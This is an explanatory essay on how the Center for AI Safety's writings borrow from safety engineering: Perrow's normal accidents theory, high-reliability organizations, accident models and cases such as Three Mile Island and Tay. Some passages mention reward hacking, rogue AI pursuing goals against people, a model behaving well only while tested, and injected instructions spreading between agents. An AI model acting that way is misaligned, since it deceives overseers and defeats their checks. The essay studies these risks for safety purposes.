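# Safety-engineering concepts in the Center for AI Safety's account of catastrophic AI risk

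## The Center for AI Safety's texts and the accident research behind them

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a research and field-building nonprofit in San Francisco. It says on a web page titled *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* that its mission is to lower the risks AI poses to whole societies by doing safety research, training new researchers and advocating for safety standards. Its director is the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks.

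The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) covers at length the danger of a machine that pursues the wrong goal, as does much writing about AI catastrophe, but it explains another part of the risk with ideas from safety engineering. This discipline studies why nuclear plants, aircraft and spacecraft fail and how people can prevent it. CAIS draws on Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory, which holds that operators of some intricate, fast-moving systems should expect accidents however well they do their jobs. It also uses research into high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Two further sources are James Reason's Swiss cheese model, which depicts imperfect defences stacked one behind another, and Nancy Leveson's systems-theoretic approach, which attributes accidents to inadequate control.

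The two main texts are *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (the Overview), and Hendrycks's university textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (the Textbook). The Textbook came out in 2024 with a 2025 copyright date.

### Hazard, accident, catastrophe, existential risk

A hazard is something that could cause harm. A hazard alone poses no risk. In Hendrycks's example, a shark endangers nobody if nobody goes into the water. His AI example of a hazard is a rapidly changing environment, because a system may behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those it was trained in. A hazard becomes a threat when somebody intends to do harm, for example by contaminating training data.

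An accident is harm that nobody intended. In the Overview, Hendrycks and colleagues use "catastrophe" for an event that devastates vast numbers of people. An existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or, in their account, a permanent dystopia. Evidence that accidents are common is not by itself evidence that any of them would become a catastrophe, much less one from which humanity could not recover.

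### From a cleaning robot to an organization

Accident-focused machine learning safety, the study of unintended harm from badly designed or badly understood learning systems, is older than CAIS's texts. In its best-known statement, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues defined an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from poor design of an AI system. They sorted accidents by where in the process the work went wrong and illustrated each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

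The designer may have written down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will knock over the vase in its path (a negative side effect), and a robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision (reward hacking). The designer may instead know the right objective but be unable to practically check it often, so the robot has to infer from a few samples which stray objects it may throw away. Amodei and colleagues called the remedy "scalable oversight". Or the objective may be right but the learning goes badly, as when a robot tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration) or uses behavior it learned in an office on a factory floor, where that behavior is dangerous (distributional shift).

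Amodei and colleagues deliberately chose everyday examples. They thought that arguments about superintelligent agents could become speculative and imprecise, and they wanted problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) still uses their categories to sort unintended harm. It clarifies that "accidental" does not mean random, since a system can do its assigned task well and still bring about what its designers wanted to avoid.

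This account leaves out organizations, though. It describes a designer and a robot that misbehaves, but not deadlines, night shifts or staff who have learned to ignore an alarm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the five problems with real cases to look for what such frameworks miss.

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, also worked with Hendrycks and Carlini on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). It sets out four research areas: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment (steering systems) and systemic safety (reducing hazards in the setting where people use the systems, such as weak cybersecurity). *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that monitoring and systemic effects make this a broader idea of safety than the 2016 one.

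The 2021 paper used accident research mostly for motivation and examples. Hendrycks and colleagues cited Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to show how hard it is to make powerful technology safe, and the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, to show how competition can harm a design. They also suggested that high-reliability organizations might one day operate machine learning systems, and that anomaly detectors, programs that flag unusual behaviour, would be a crucial tool for them. According to a report for the Department of Defense that they cited, about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development.

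They doubted that existing safety methods would carry over to machine learning. Methods for electromechanical hardware had not generalized to software, and they expected software methods to fall short for machine learning too. A trained network's behaviour comes from numerical weights that nobody wrote and that are hard to read. Testers can check the network only case by case, and a short patch will not make it free of errors.

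*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), published a year later, was more confident in tone. Hendrycks and Mazeika complained that writing on existential risk from AI relied on "a form of inchoate hazard analysis", and they offered instead concepts that dozens of industries already used. They defined these concepts, listed design principles (backup components, fail-safes, several layers of defence) and divided risks by scope. One scope is the single AI system. Another, "operational risks", covers an organization's ability to run such a system safely, with alarm fatigue, stolen models and a weak safety culture among the examples. This category looks like the precursor of organizational risk in the Overview.

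In the 2022 paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika also criticized older methods of analysis, which often look for a root cause that sets off a sequence of events ending in failure. They objected that such a sequence leaves out the feedback loops and remote causes that modern systems are full of. They concluded that requiring every safety project in their field to show a direct link to a particular failure would exclude work on indirect causes, such as making safety features cheaper or improving a laboratory's culture. They saw safety as a property of the whole sociotechnical system, the people and the technology together.

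The 2021 and 2022 papers list universities and companies as their authors' affiliations. The Overview has CAIS on its title page and addresses a general audience. Its contribution was to treat accidents inside organizations as one of the main routes to an AI catastrophe, and to recommend specific remedies such as outside testing, internal audit and a chief risk officer.

One case that Hendrycks and colleagues cite in the Overview shows how much the meaning of "accident" had changed since 2016. OpenAI researchers were training a language model to write helpful, uplifting text when they mistakenly flipped the sign of the reward during a code cleanup. Overnight, the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. Under the 2016 scheme, this is an implementation error that gave the system the wrong objective. The Overview places it under organizational risk, where the relevant detail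 is that nobody stopped the run until morning.

The Textbook turned these scattered borrowings into a chapter of about sixty pages, with equations for risk, eight design principles, a survey of accident models and a discussion of rare extreme events. Hendrycks opens the chapter by warning that copying safety protocols from aircraft or nuclear weapons may mislead people or leave gaps, because each technology has its own uses and risks. He wants a general framework instead, and treats AI safety as "a special case of safety engineering".

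This rules out copying a checklist from aviation, but it does less to resolve the doubt from 2021. Safety engineers learned their general principles from aircraft, power plants and spacecraft, so whether those principles hold for trained networks still depends on how similar the networks are to those systems.

### The four sources of risk

The Overview divides catastrophic AI risk into four sources and assigns each a type of cause. Hendrycks keeps these four sources in the introduction to the Textbook and says which chapter covers each in more depth.

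| Source of risk | What it covers | Type of cause | Textbook chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People use AI to do harm on purpose | Intentional | Governance |
| AI race | Competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them | Environmental or structural | Collective Action Problems |
| Organizational risks | Accidents arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organizations that develop them | Accidental | Safety Engineering |
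| Rogue AIs | Systems more intelligent than people pursue goals against human interests | Internal | Single-Agent Safety |

The causes come from *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy's (2015) survey of the ways an AI system could become dangerous. He thought the science-fiction route, in which a machine wakes up and rebels, was probably the least likely. His table, which *The AI risk repository* (2024) reproduces, sorts the pathways by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, from within the system itself). Hendrycks and colleagues kept the causes and dropped the timing. In the Overview, they also changed the meaning of "environment" from outside factors that make a system dangerous to competition among the companies and states that build AI.

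Hendrycks calls the match between sources and chapters loose and imperfect, but it shows where the explanations come from. The chapter matched to AI races rests largely on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by betraying the other, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The chapter then covers bargaining theory and evolutionary pressures. Most of CAIS's explanation of why a laboratory would knowingly cut corners therefore comes from outside safety engineering, although the Safety Engineering chapter lists competitive pressure among the conditions that weaken safety and refers readers to the chapter on collective action.

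In the Overview, Hendrycks and colleagues separate organizational risks from the AI race to show that catastrophes can happen without rivals. Challenger flew when the space race had largely faded, and Chernobyl was a state-run project with no international competitor. But they also say that one source of risk can lead to another. A race may lead a company to spend less on information security, and a model may then leak to someone with bad intentions. Even their story about organizational risk, in which a company's executives keep overruling their chief risk officer, ends in malicious use, with terrorists using the company's model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The four labels are best read as places where trouble can start, rather than as separate kinds of catastrophe.

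### Component failure models and systemic models

An accident model is a theory of how and why accidents happen. Hendrycks divides these models into two types, and the distinction is present throughout the ideas CAIS borrows from safety engineering.

Component failure models trace harm along a path of failed parts or events so that an analyst can find the path and block it. For a rock climber, chalk on the hands makes a fall less likely, and a cushioned floor makes it less harmful. An analyst can draw the fall as the knot of a bow tie, with preventive measures on the left and protective ones on the right, and then look for gaps on either side. A fault tree works backward from the bad outcome. If a pump stops, the cause may be a mechanical or an electrical failure. An electrical failure may come from a blown fuse, and the fuse may have blown because of a shorted wire or a power surge.

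Systemic models look at the conditions under which all the parts operate. The Textbook gives the example of a crowded party where guests keep spilling drinks. The organizer could ask the guests who spilled drinks last time to be more careful, or could reduce crowding by renting a bigger room or inviting fewer people. Nobody can prove that crowding caused any particular spill, since each has its own immediate cause, such as a jogged elbow, but crowding strongly affects how many spills there are.

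Hendrycks has further reasons for preferring the systemic family in complex cases. One is that accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. In 1999, for example, NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed because sensors in its legs registered the unfolding of the legs as a touchdown, and the software shut off the thrusters that were slowing the descent. Another reason is that causes can be circular. If a program ranks advertisements by clicks, the top one will get many clicks partly because it is at the top. If the program underestimates that effect, it may keep a less relevant advertisement there indefinitely, and no single event explains the error.

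He says that safety engineers largely consider the component failure models overly simplistic and outdated. The Textbook classifies the Swiss cheese model as one of these, yet the Overview features it as its picture of how to make an AI laboratory safer. CAIS's texts use both families of models, and which one a passage uses affects how much its claims can support.

### What would make this a theory of catastrophe

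Hendrycks and colleagues write in the Overview that malicious actors, competitive pressure and organizational failings accompany many high-risk technologies, and that only rogue AI is a risk unique to AI. By their account, then, the part of their scheme that draws on accident research describes risks that AI shares with other high-risk technologies.

That is not a defect in itself, since a general account of accidents can be true of AI laboratories and useful to the people who run them. But a theory of catastrophe also has to explain how an accident at one company could leave humanity unable to recover, which no industrial accident has come close to doing. Chernobyl contaminated large parts of Europe but never put humanity in that danger. The theory has to identify which features of AI, or of the organizations that build it, make such an outcome possible. It should also identify systems or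 organizations in which a catastrophe is unlikely, so that experience could count against the theory.

CAIS combines ideas from Perrow, Reason and Leveson with research on high-reliability organizations. The combination may yield claims of this kind that none of these sources yields alone. If it does not, CAIS has a general account of accidents with AI examples, which may still be worth having.

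## Normal accidents theory: why accidents are expected in complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accidents theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He called some accidents "normal", though he thought they were rare, because they follow from how the parts of certain systems fit together. Good equipment and careful staff can therefore delay an accident in such a system but cannot rule it out.

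Perrow opens the book with the story of a bad morning. Someone with a job interview finds that the glass coffee pot has cracked on the stove, makes coffee in an old one, leaves late and in a hurry, and locks the keys inside. A friend has the spare key. The neighbour's car won't start. A labour dispute has stopped the buses, so there are no free taxis either. Each failure is trivial, and most of them had a backup. Together they make this person miss the interview, and nobody planning the day would have thought of that combination.

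### Complex interactions and tight coupling

Interactions are linear when parts affect one another in an order that people expect and can see. If one station jams on an assembly line, even a huge one, half-finished goods pile up behind it and anyone can see where the problem is. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand at the time. Complexity has little to do with size. A small chemical plant can be complex if one heater serves two processes, if unrelated pipes run side by side, or if staff have to infer the state of a tank from a gauge elsewhere.

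Coupling describes how much slack there is between the parts of a system. Perrow, quoted in the legal scholar Maas's *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* (2018), defines tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give between two items". In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, swap a part or do things in a different order. In a tightly coupled system, they cannot delay the process or reorder its steps, and the only spare capacity is what the designers built in.

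Perrow put the two dimensions on a chart and placed whole industries on it. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, list these among his examples:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear power plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, single-goal agencies | Universities, military expeditions |

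A dam can fail terribly, but engineers know how dams fail and can watch for the signs. A university's departments, budgets and timetables interact in odd ways, but this rarely does much damage because, for example, a colleague can teach the class of a professor who falls ill.

According to normal accidents theory, accidents are expected in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, several small failures can combine in a way that no one planned for and that operators cannot see. Tight coupling lets the failures spread before the operators work out what is happening. A plant with 1,000 parts that can fail has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million possible groups of three. Most are harmless, but however carefully engineers work, they cannot examine every combination as they can each part.

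Perrow also argued that no organization could both decentralize and centralize authority, as a complex, tightly coupled system requires. Complexity means that the people on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise, because headquarters cannot know what is going on, but tight coupling calls for central control so that everyone carries out rehearsed responses at once. Researchers on high-reliability organizations replied that they had found organizations that did both.

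### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. A reactor core still gives off heat after shutdown, and water has to carry that heat away. Emergency pumps started as designed, but a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines kept their water from reaching the steam generators.

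Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened but then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Meanwhile, an instrument showed the water level rising in one vessel, so the operators concluded that the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

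This is the kind of sequence Perrow had in mind. The operators had to rely on indirect signs, some of them misleading. A stuck valve and a misleading light are both routine faults, but together they led trained people to deprive a reactor of water while believing they were protecting it.

To illustrate the theory, Hendrycks and colleagues write in the Overview that a yellow maintenance tag covered the valve position lights in the emergency feedwater lines, which kept the operators from noticing that a critical valve was closed. In the official inquiry's slightly different account, two valves were closed and the tag covered only one of the two lights. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noted that the emergency pumps were running but did not notice either light. Nobody knows why he missed the uncovered one. The operators found and opened the valves about eight minutes into the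 accident. The delay added to the confusion but did far less harm than the stuck relief valve.

The tag was real, but it explains only half of one oversight, which was not central to the accident. The inquiry also found problems that look more like neglect, which better managers could have corrected. Running the plant with those valves closed violated its licence. A shift supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms were always lit in the control room. Many instruments were out of calibration, and nobody systematically checked the valves when shifts changed.

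The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has pressed this point against Perrow. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, on a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island. If so, somebody had foreseen the decisive combination, and the failure was in not passing on the warning. Perrow can answer that every large plant has lit alarms, stray tags and unread memos, and that people can tell which ones mattered only in hindsight. That answer is fair for the tag but weaker for the relief valve, because the earlier incident had already shown which combination to fear.

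### What the Overview keeps

Hendrycks and colleagues accept Perrow's premise that accidents in complex systems are inevitable, and argue that they are harder to avoid with AI than with nuclear power. Engineers build reactors on well-established theory and test the components to extremes, yet accidents still happen. Deep learning has no comparable theory, and researchers often cannot explain why a design choice works, even after seeing that it does. Its components are also less reliable, since a trained network makes mistakes in ordinary use while a gas tank rarely fails. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that organizations should not focus solely on eliminating accidents, but should also make sure that accidents do not cascade into catastrophes.

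The same part of the Overview makes two further arguments that don't depend on Perrow's theory. The first is that breakthroughs arrive without warning. Two years before they flew, the Wright brothers thought powered flight was fifty years away. The second is that serious flaws can take years to surface. Doctors prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness before anyone knew that it caused birth defects, and the program KataGo played Go far better than people until researchers discovered a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently. Both arguments are decent reasons to release a technology slowly, but their examples are not normal accidents. Thalidomide, for instance, caused harm on its own rather than through the interaction of many parts.

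The Overview bases its case for inevitability on complexity alone and mentions "loose coupling" only later, in a list of design principles for laboratories. Perrow's theory requires both complexity and tight coupling. He argued that a complex system with plenty of slack, such as a university, has mishaps but recovers from them. Stopping cascades is therefore a matter of coupling, and a laboratory's ability to do it depends on how much slack its systems have or could have.

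### What the Overview drops

Perrow ended his book by sorting technologies according to how much catastrophe they could cause and how costly it would be to do without them. He wanted society to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict marine shipping and recombinant DNA work, and tolerate and improve technologies such as chemical plants and air travel. Hendrycks and colleagues cite his explanation of why accidents happen in their discussion of organizational risk, but do not mention these recommendations.

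*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) does address Perrow's argument that some technologies should be abandoned. It reduces his scheme to technologies we should abandon and technologies we should redesign, and says that abandoning AI "is not an option" because hopes for a better future usually involve better AI. This rejects abandonment too quickly. Perrow asked what the alternatives would cost, and the answer surely differs between a spam filter and a system that controls weapons. Someone could accept most AI and still use his test to rule out particular uses.

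Perrow's middle category, restriction, is closest to the Overview's advice that laboratories can delay training or deploying more powerful systems until current ones have proven safe over time. Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to bear the burden of proof, and they recommend a staged release, in which a company gradually expands access and fixes failures as they appear.

Time-testing works well for a flaw that is always there, like KataGo's, because enough users will eventually run into it. It works less well for the accidents Perrow described, because a rare combination may not come up during years of safe operation, and everybody then feels reassured by the clean record. Maas adds that with an opaque system it may be unclear what a near-accident would even look like, so the staff may not recognize the warnings they get. A staged release still adds slack, which Perrow's theory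 supports, because fewer people depend on the system when something goes wrong and the company has more time to react.

The Overview also recommends layering many safety measures. Perrow doubted that added safety devices help much in complex systems, because each device is one more part that can fail or interact with the rest. One of his cases was the Fermi reactor near Detroit. In 1966, pieces of metal that the builders had added late as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

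Maas applies this to AI. Automatic fail-safes, software that monitors its own performance, and tripwires that trigger on suspicious behaviour can fail unnoticed or react in unexpected ways. They can also make people careless. During the 2003 Gulf War, semi-autonomous Patriot air defences misidentified friendly aircraft, and the human operators who were supposed to check the machine authorized the shots out of habit. Williams and Yampolskiy similarly argue that a machine that reports only that something has gone wrong is easier to repair than one that gives a plausible but wrong explanation of its fault.

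However, this counts more against safety measures that add parts than against those that add slack. In 2016, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay began posting hate speech after users manipulated it. Williams and Yampolskiy suggest that a person should have checked each post before it went out. This would have slowed Tay down without adding machinery whose behaviour anyone had to predict. A second program that screened the posts would have been faster, but Perrow's doubt applies mainly to that program, because it would itself have needed watching. The Overview's list of remedies includes both types of measure without separating them.

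### Where AI systems fall on the chart

Maas thinks that AI systems meet all of Perrow's criteria. He considers them complex because nobody can formally prove how a trained network will behave, its outputs can vary by chance, and after a failure it may be unclear whether the fault lay in a sensor, the training data, a hostile input or something else. He considers them tightly coupled because systems such as trading programs and cyber weapons act faster than a reactor, so a human supervisor may be unable to step in.

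Bianchi and colleagues agree about complexity. They note that machine translation once ran in separate steps, with a check at each step that could catch an error before it moved on, and that a single network now does the whole job without those checks. But they classify current AI as loosely coupled, because few systems in early 2023 fed one model's output into another. They place only future AI among systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The article is not quite consistent about this, since it also describes voice assistants as tightly coupled to credit cards and outside apps, and cites children who ordered toys without their parents realizing.

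The disagreement comes largely from where each author draws the boundary of the system. If the system is only a model, coupling means links between models. If it also includes a stock exchange or a bank account, almost anything the model does can have an immediate effect. Complexity raises a similar problem, because Perrow's term describes relations between parts, and an opaque network is not by itself a complex system in that sense. A classifier that nobody understands is fairly harmless if its answers go into a file that a clerk reads next week. Opacity matters once other systems depend on the network and their operators cannot predict what it will do.

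Maas allows for exceptions. Algorithms that advise on prison sentences can be badly biased, but courts act on their output slowly enough for somebody to look for errors. In healthcare or transport, everyone involved has an interest in safety and so a reason to share lessons. Military rivals lack both the time to look for errors and the shared interest in safety. The worst case he describes is a "flash war", an escalation between automated systems that resembles a sudden stock market crash.

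An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a task over many steps, using other software. A chatbot's mistake has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent that can run code, send messages and spend money acts on its own mistakes and builds its next step on the last one. Agents also read text written by other programs, including other agents, so an error or a malicious instruction can spread by routes that no designer planned. By Perrow's criteria, these features move a system towards tighter coupling and more complex interactions, the combination he considered most dangerous. How far they move it depends on the permissions that people give the agent. An agent that drafts an email and waits for approval remains loosely coupled, even if its model is poorly understood.

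### Trying to measure complexity and coupling

Perrow admitted that he had placed industries on his chart by judgement, because there was no reliable way to measure either axis. Williams and Yampolskiy tried to turn the axes into scores for AI. An analyst rates the coupling and complexity around each "target", their term for something the AI controls. A grid converts the two ratings into a "system accident risk" from low to catastrophic. A separate grid estimates the damage, based on the amount of energy in the system and the "knowledge gap", which is how far people's use of a technology has run ahead of their understanding of it.

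They tried the method on a Roomba robot vacuum, on Tay, and on HAL-9000, the fictional spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills crew members.

| System and target | Coupling | Interactions | System accident risk | Potential damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba: its movement | Medium | Moderate | Medium | Low |
| Roomba: clean floors | Loose | Linear | Low | Low |
| HAL-9000: life support | Tight | Moderate | High | Low |
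| HAL-9000: navigation | Loose | Moderate | Low | Medium |
| HAL-9000: dealings with the crew | Medium | Complex | High | Medium |
| Tay: its posts | Tight | Complex | Catastrophic | Low |

Tay oddly gets a worse accident score than HAL, which kills astronauts, but this is defensible because the score measures how readily trouble spreads, not how many people it kills. The low damage rating for HAL's life support is harder to defend, since Williams and Yampolskiy put the maximum loss there at ten billion dollars and four lives. The rating is low because life support uses little energy. Energy is a reasonable guide to the damage a dam or a reactor can do, but it is a poor guide for software and would be even worse for the dangers in the Overview that spread as information, such as a stolen model.

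The scores also depend heavily on who gives them. Williams and Yampolskiy use only three grades of coupling, because finer ones would probably be arbitrary, but then ask for a score from one to five. They call the difference between linear and complex interactions "ultimately subjective", since a process that baffles a beginner may look simple to an expert. They had expected a hijacked Roomba to do a few hundred dollars' worth of damage at most, but they report in a footnote that a similar robot caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free her.

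Their other questions are more promising. They ask how long an AI's output takes to have an effect, how well the operators can see what the system is doing, how often anybody looks, and how easily someone could correct it or switch it off. An engineer can measure the time, at least to within an order of magnitude. The answers to these four questions come close to measuring slack, so coupling looks roughly measurable. Complexity does not look measurable yet, because it depends on what the people in charge understand, and nobody may understand trained networks very well.

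Writers who apply the theory also give conflicting advice. Hendrycks and colleagues tell laboratories to decentralize components so that a fault in one is less likely to bring down the others. Williams and Yampolskiy tell anyone whose system scores medium or worse to reduce complexity and add central control around the AI. Yet they also say that centralization tightens coupling, so by their own reasoning their remedy lowers the complexity score but raises the coupling score. A laboratory that wants to follow Perrow would have to decide which danger is greater for its own system, and neither text explains how.

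### Whether evidence could count against the theory

Critics complain that no evidence could refute Perrow's theory. If a plant runs for thirty years without a disaster, a defender can say that one has not happened yet, or that the plant was less tightly coupled than it seemed. If a disaster does happen, the defender can say that the plant was complex all along.

Organizational researchers led by Samir Shrivastava, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy summarize, tried to defend the theory by considering how long an accident takes to happen. Defences weaken and shift, so some accident will get through eventually, but that may take much longer than the system's working life. In that case, they write, "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes". This reconciles the theory with the good safety records of some organizations. It also makes "inevitable" a much weaker claim, and the Overview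 uses the word without giving a time scale.

The theory is easier to test by comparing similar systems, since the more complex and tightly coupled ones should have more accidents. Frederick Wolf measured complexity and coupling at American oil refineries and found more hazardous releases at the more complex ones, which is some support for Perrow. AI lacks the records for such a comparison. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found some malicious intent in only eight. That suggests most recorded AI failures are accidents, but it doesn't separate those caused by unforeseen combinations of faults from those caused by one bad component, a distinction Perrow's theory depends on.

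Todd La Porte, a leading researcher on high-reliability organizations and an opponent of normal accidents theory, still valued it for countering decision-makers who make unrealistic assumptions about systems they control only in name. AI company executives could benefit from the theory in the same way, even without proof that an accident is certain.

Perrow later limited the theory's scope, writing that several of the most famous disasters, including the Bhopal gas leak and the loss of Challenger, were not normal accidents. He blamed them on leaders who had not tried very hard to prevent them. That makes Challenger an awkward opening example for the Overview's chapter, which calls accidents inevitable. Engineers had warned before the launch about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, and managers could have listened.

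## High-reliability organizations and safety culture

Some organizations have had far fewer disasters than a reader of Perrow would expect. In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study a few of them. Disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak had drawn them to the subject, but they studied organizations that could have failed badly and had not. Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. The group came to call these high-reliability organizations, or HROs.

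### The Berkeley studies

The group chose to study the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric. Accounts differ on what they studied at the utility. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) say in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that it was the management of the power grid, while Roberts says in a later retrospective, *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, that it was the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The work began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organizations found they faced much the same problems.

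Roberts recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use, because writing a questionnaire requires already knowing roughly what is going on. So the researchers went to sea, following the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise from California to the South China Sea under a total of four captains. One researcher tried arranging aircraft on the model that crews use to plan the flight deck, and jammed it so badly that on the real deck the crew would have had to push a plane over the side.

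Conditions on an aircraft carrier seem likely to cause accidents. Planes take off and land on a short, pitching runway near fuel and live bombs. Many of the crew are about twenty years old, and almost all of them leave within about forty months. Rochlin and colleagues concluded that this turnover partly helps, because the crew is always teaching newcomers, who keep asking why the crew does things a certain way.

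Cables stop each incoming plane, and the crew has to set the cables' four engines to suit the plane's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen in on the settings, and the experienced ones react at once to anything that doesn't fit the routine. By April 1987 the Enterprise had made 250,000 of these landings, which took about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced crew members guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years.

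The navy has a steep hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck must halt flight operations on seeing certain dangers, without asking anyone. Superiors may criticize the decision later, but they do not punish a wrong call and often praise a right one in public. This was the group's answer to Perrow, who thought no organization could be both centralized and decentralized. Rank determines who makes routine decisions, but when the pace of operations increases, decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem.

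### The five traits

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the research into five traits. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich later set them out for AI researchers in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), which gives practices for each.

| Trait | What it means | A practice |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | People treat small errors as signs of wider trouble, and worry when nothing goes wrong | Staff report every mistake and study near misses |
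| Reluctance to simplify interpretations | People keep several explanations of an event open | Staff rotate between jobs, and reviewers argue against the accepted view |
| Sensitivity to operations | Somebody always knows what the whole system is doing | A small group keeps checking whether known inputs explain the system's behaviour |
| Commitment to resilience | People expect surprises and prepare to recover from them | Teams rehearse improvising with people they do not usually work with |
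| Underspecification of structures (later "deference to expertise") | Decisions go to whoever knows most, whatever their rank | Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations |

Preoccupation with failure depends on how managers treat bad news. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, an online summary of the 1999 paper, mentions an engineer who received champagne for admitting a costly error, and a sailor who earned a commendation for reporting a lost tool, although the report grounded every aircraft. Weick and his co-authors also cited research by Amy Edmondson, who found that better-led hospital nursing units reported more errors because nurses there were more willing to discuss them. A low incident count can therefore mean either that an organization is safe or that its staff are afraid to report errors.

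They thought these habits helped with both of Perrow's dimensions, because alert people understand more of a complex system and can interrupt a tightly coupled one.

### Safety culture in the Overview

Hendrycks and colleagues call preoccupation with failure a key characteristic of high-reliability organizations and describe it much as Dietterich does. They also mention scanning for future risks and practising for surprises, which correspond to resilience. They address reluctance to simplify only indirectly, by recommending diversity of thought, and do not mention sensitivity to operations or deference to expertise.

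Hendrycks and colleagues leave out deference to expertise, which is a serious omission. In their example of an OpenAI model that learned overnight to write hateful text, the run continued until morning. An aircraft carrier would have had someone on watch with a duty to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues want everyone in a company to take personal responsibility for safety and to be able to raise concerns without fear of retribution, but an engineer who can raise a concern may still not be able to stop a training run.

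The Center for AI Safety also uses the broader term "safety culture". In an organization with a strong safety culture, people have internalized the safety rules and see safety as a key objective rather than a constraint on their work. As an example of a poor one, the Center cites Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, who said that until 1977 the US Air Force had set the codes for unlocking its missiles to eight zeros, which would have made the locks useless. The Air Force later denied this.

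Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend a questioning attitude, the habit of checking current conditions for inconsistencies. They think this might have prevented the explosion at Chernobyl. They recommend a security mindset as well, an idea from computer security. It means imagining that somebody is trying to make the system fail, and planning for the worst case instead of the average one.

HRO research has much less to offer on security. The Berkeley group observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when the crew's problems were weather, fatigue and error. A thief who wants to copy a model will look for whatever the staff do not routinely check, and a model might behave well only while it is being tested. In either case, a month without incidents is poor evidence of safety, and learning from honest mistakes is not enough.

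Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against "safetywashing", which means overstating a commitment to safety. A company might publicize its dedication to safety while employing very few people to work on it, or advertise better reasoning as closer adherence to human values. Safety gains can be hard to tell apart from capability gains, because training a model to suit its users makes it less likely to produce toxic text but also more capable, and therefore more dangerous in other ways. They want researchers to measure both effects and to count as progress only improvements in safety relative to general capabilities.

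Carriers have no exact equivalent of this, since a better landing procedure doesn't make the aircraft more dangerous. But HRO research has its own version of safetywashing. Roberts quotes Weick's complaint that "HRO" had become a catchword, which let people think they could move on to other things once they had earned the title.

### What the Overview asks of AI companies

Hendrycks and colleagues want each company to appoint a chief risk officer, a senior executive who assesses the dangers of its systems and reviews decisions to train or release them. They also want a separate internal audit team to check how well the company manages risk and report directly to the board. They take both measures from industries such as finance and medicine. They also recommend a response plan, the only one of these three measures they trace to high-reliability organizations. The plan lists likely incidents,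 describes how the company will handle and communicate them, and assigns each person a role.

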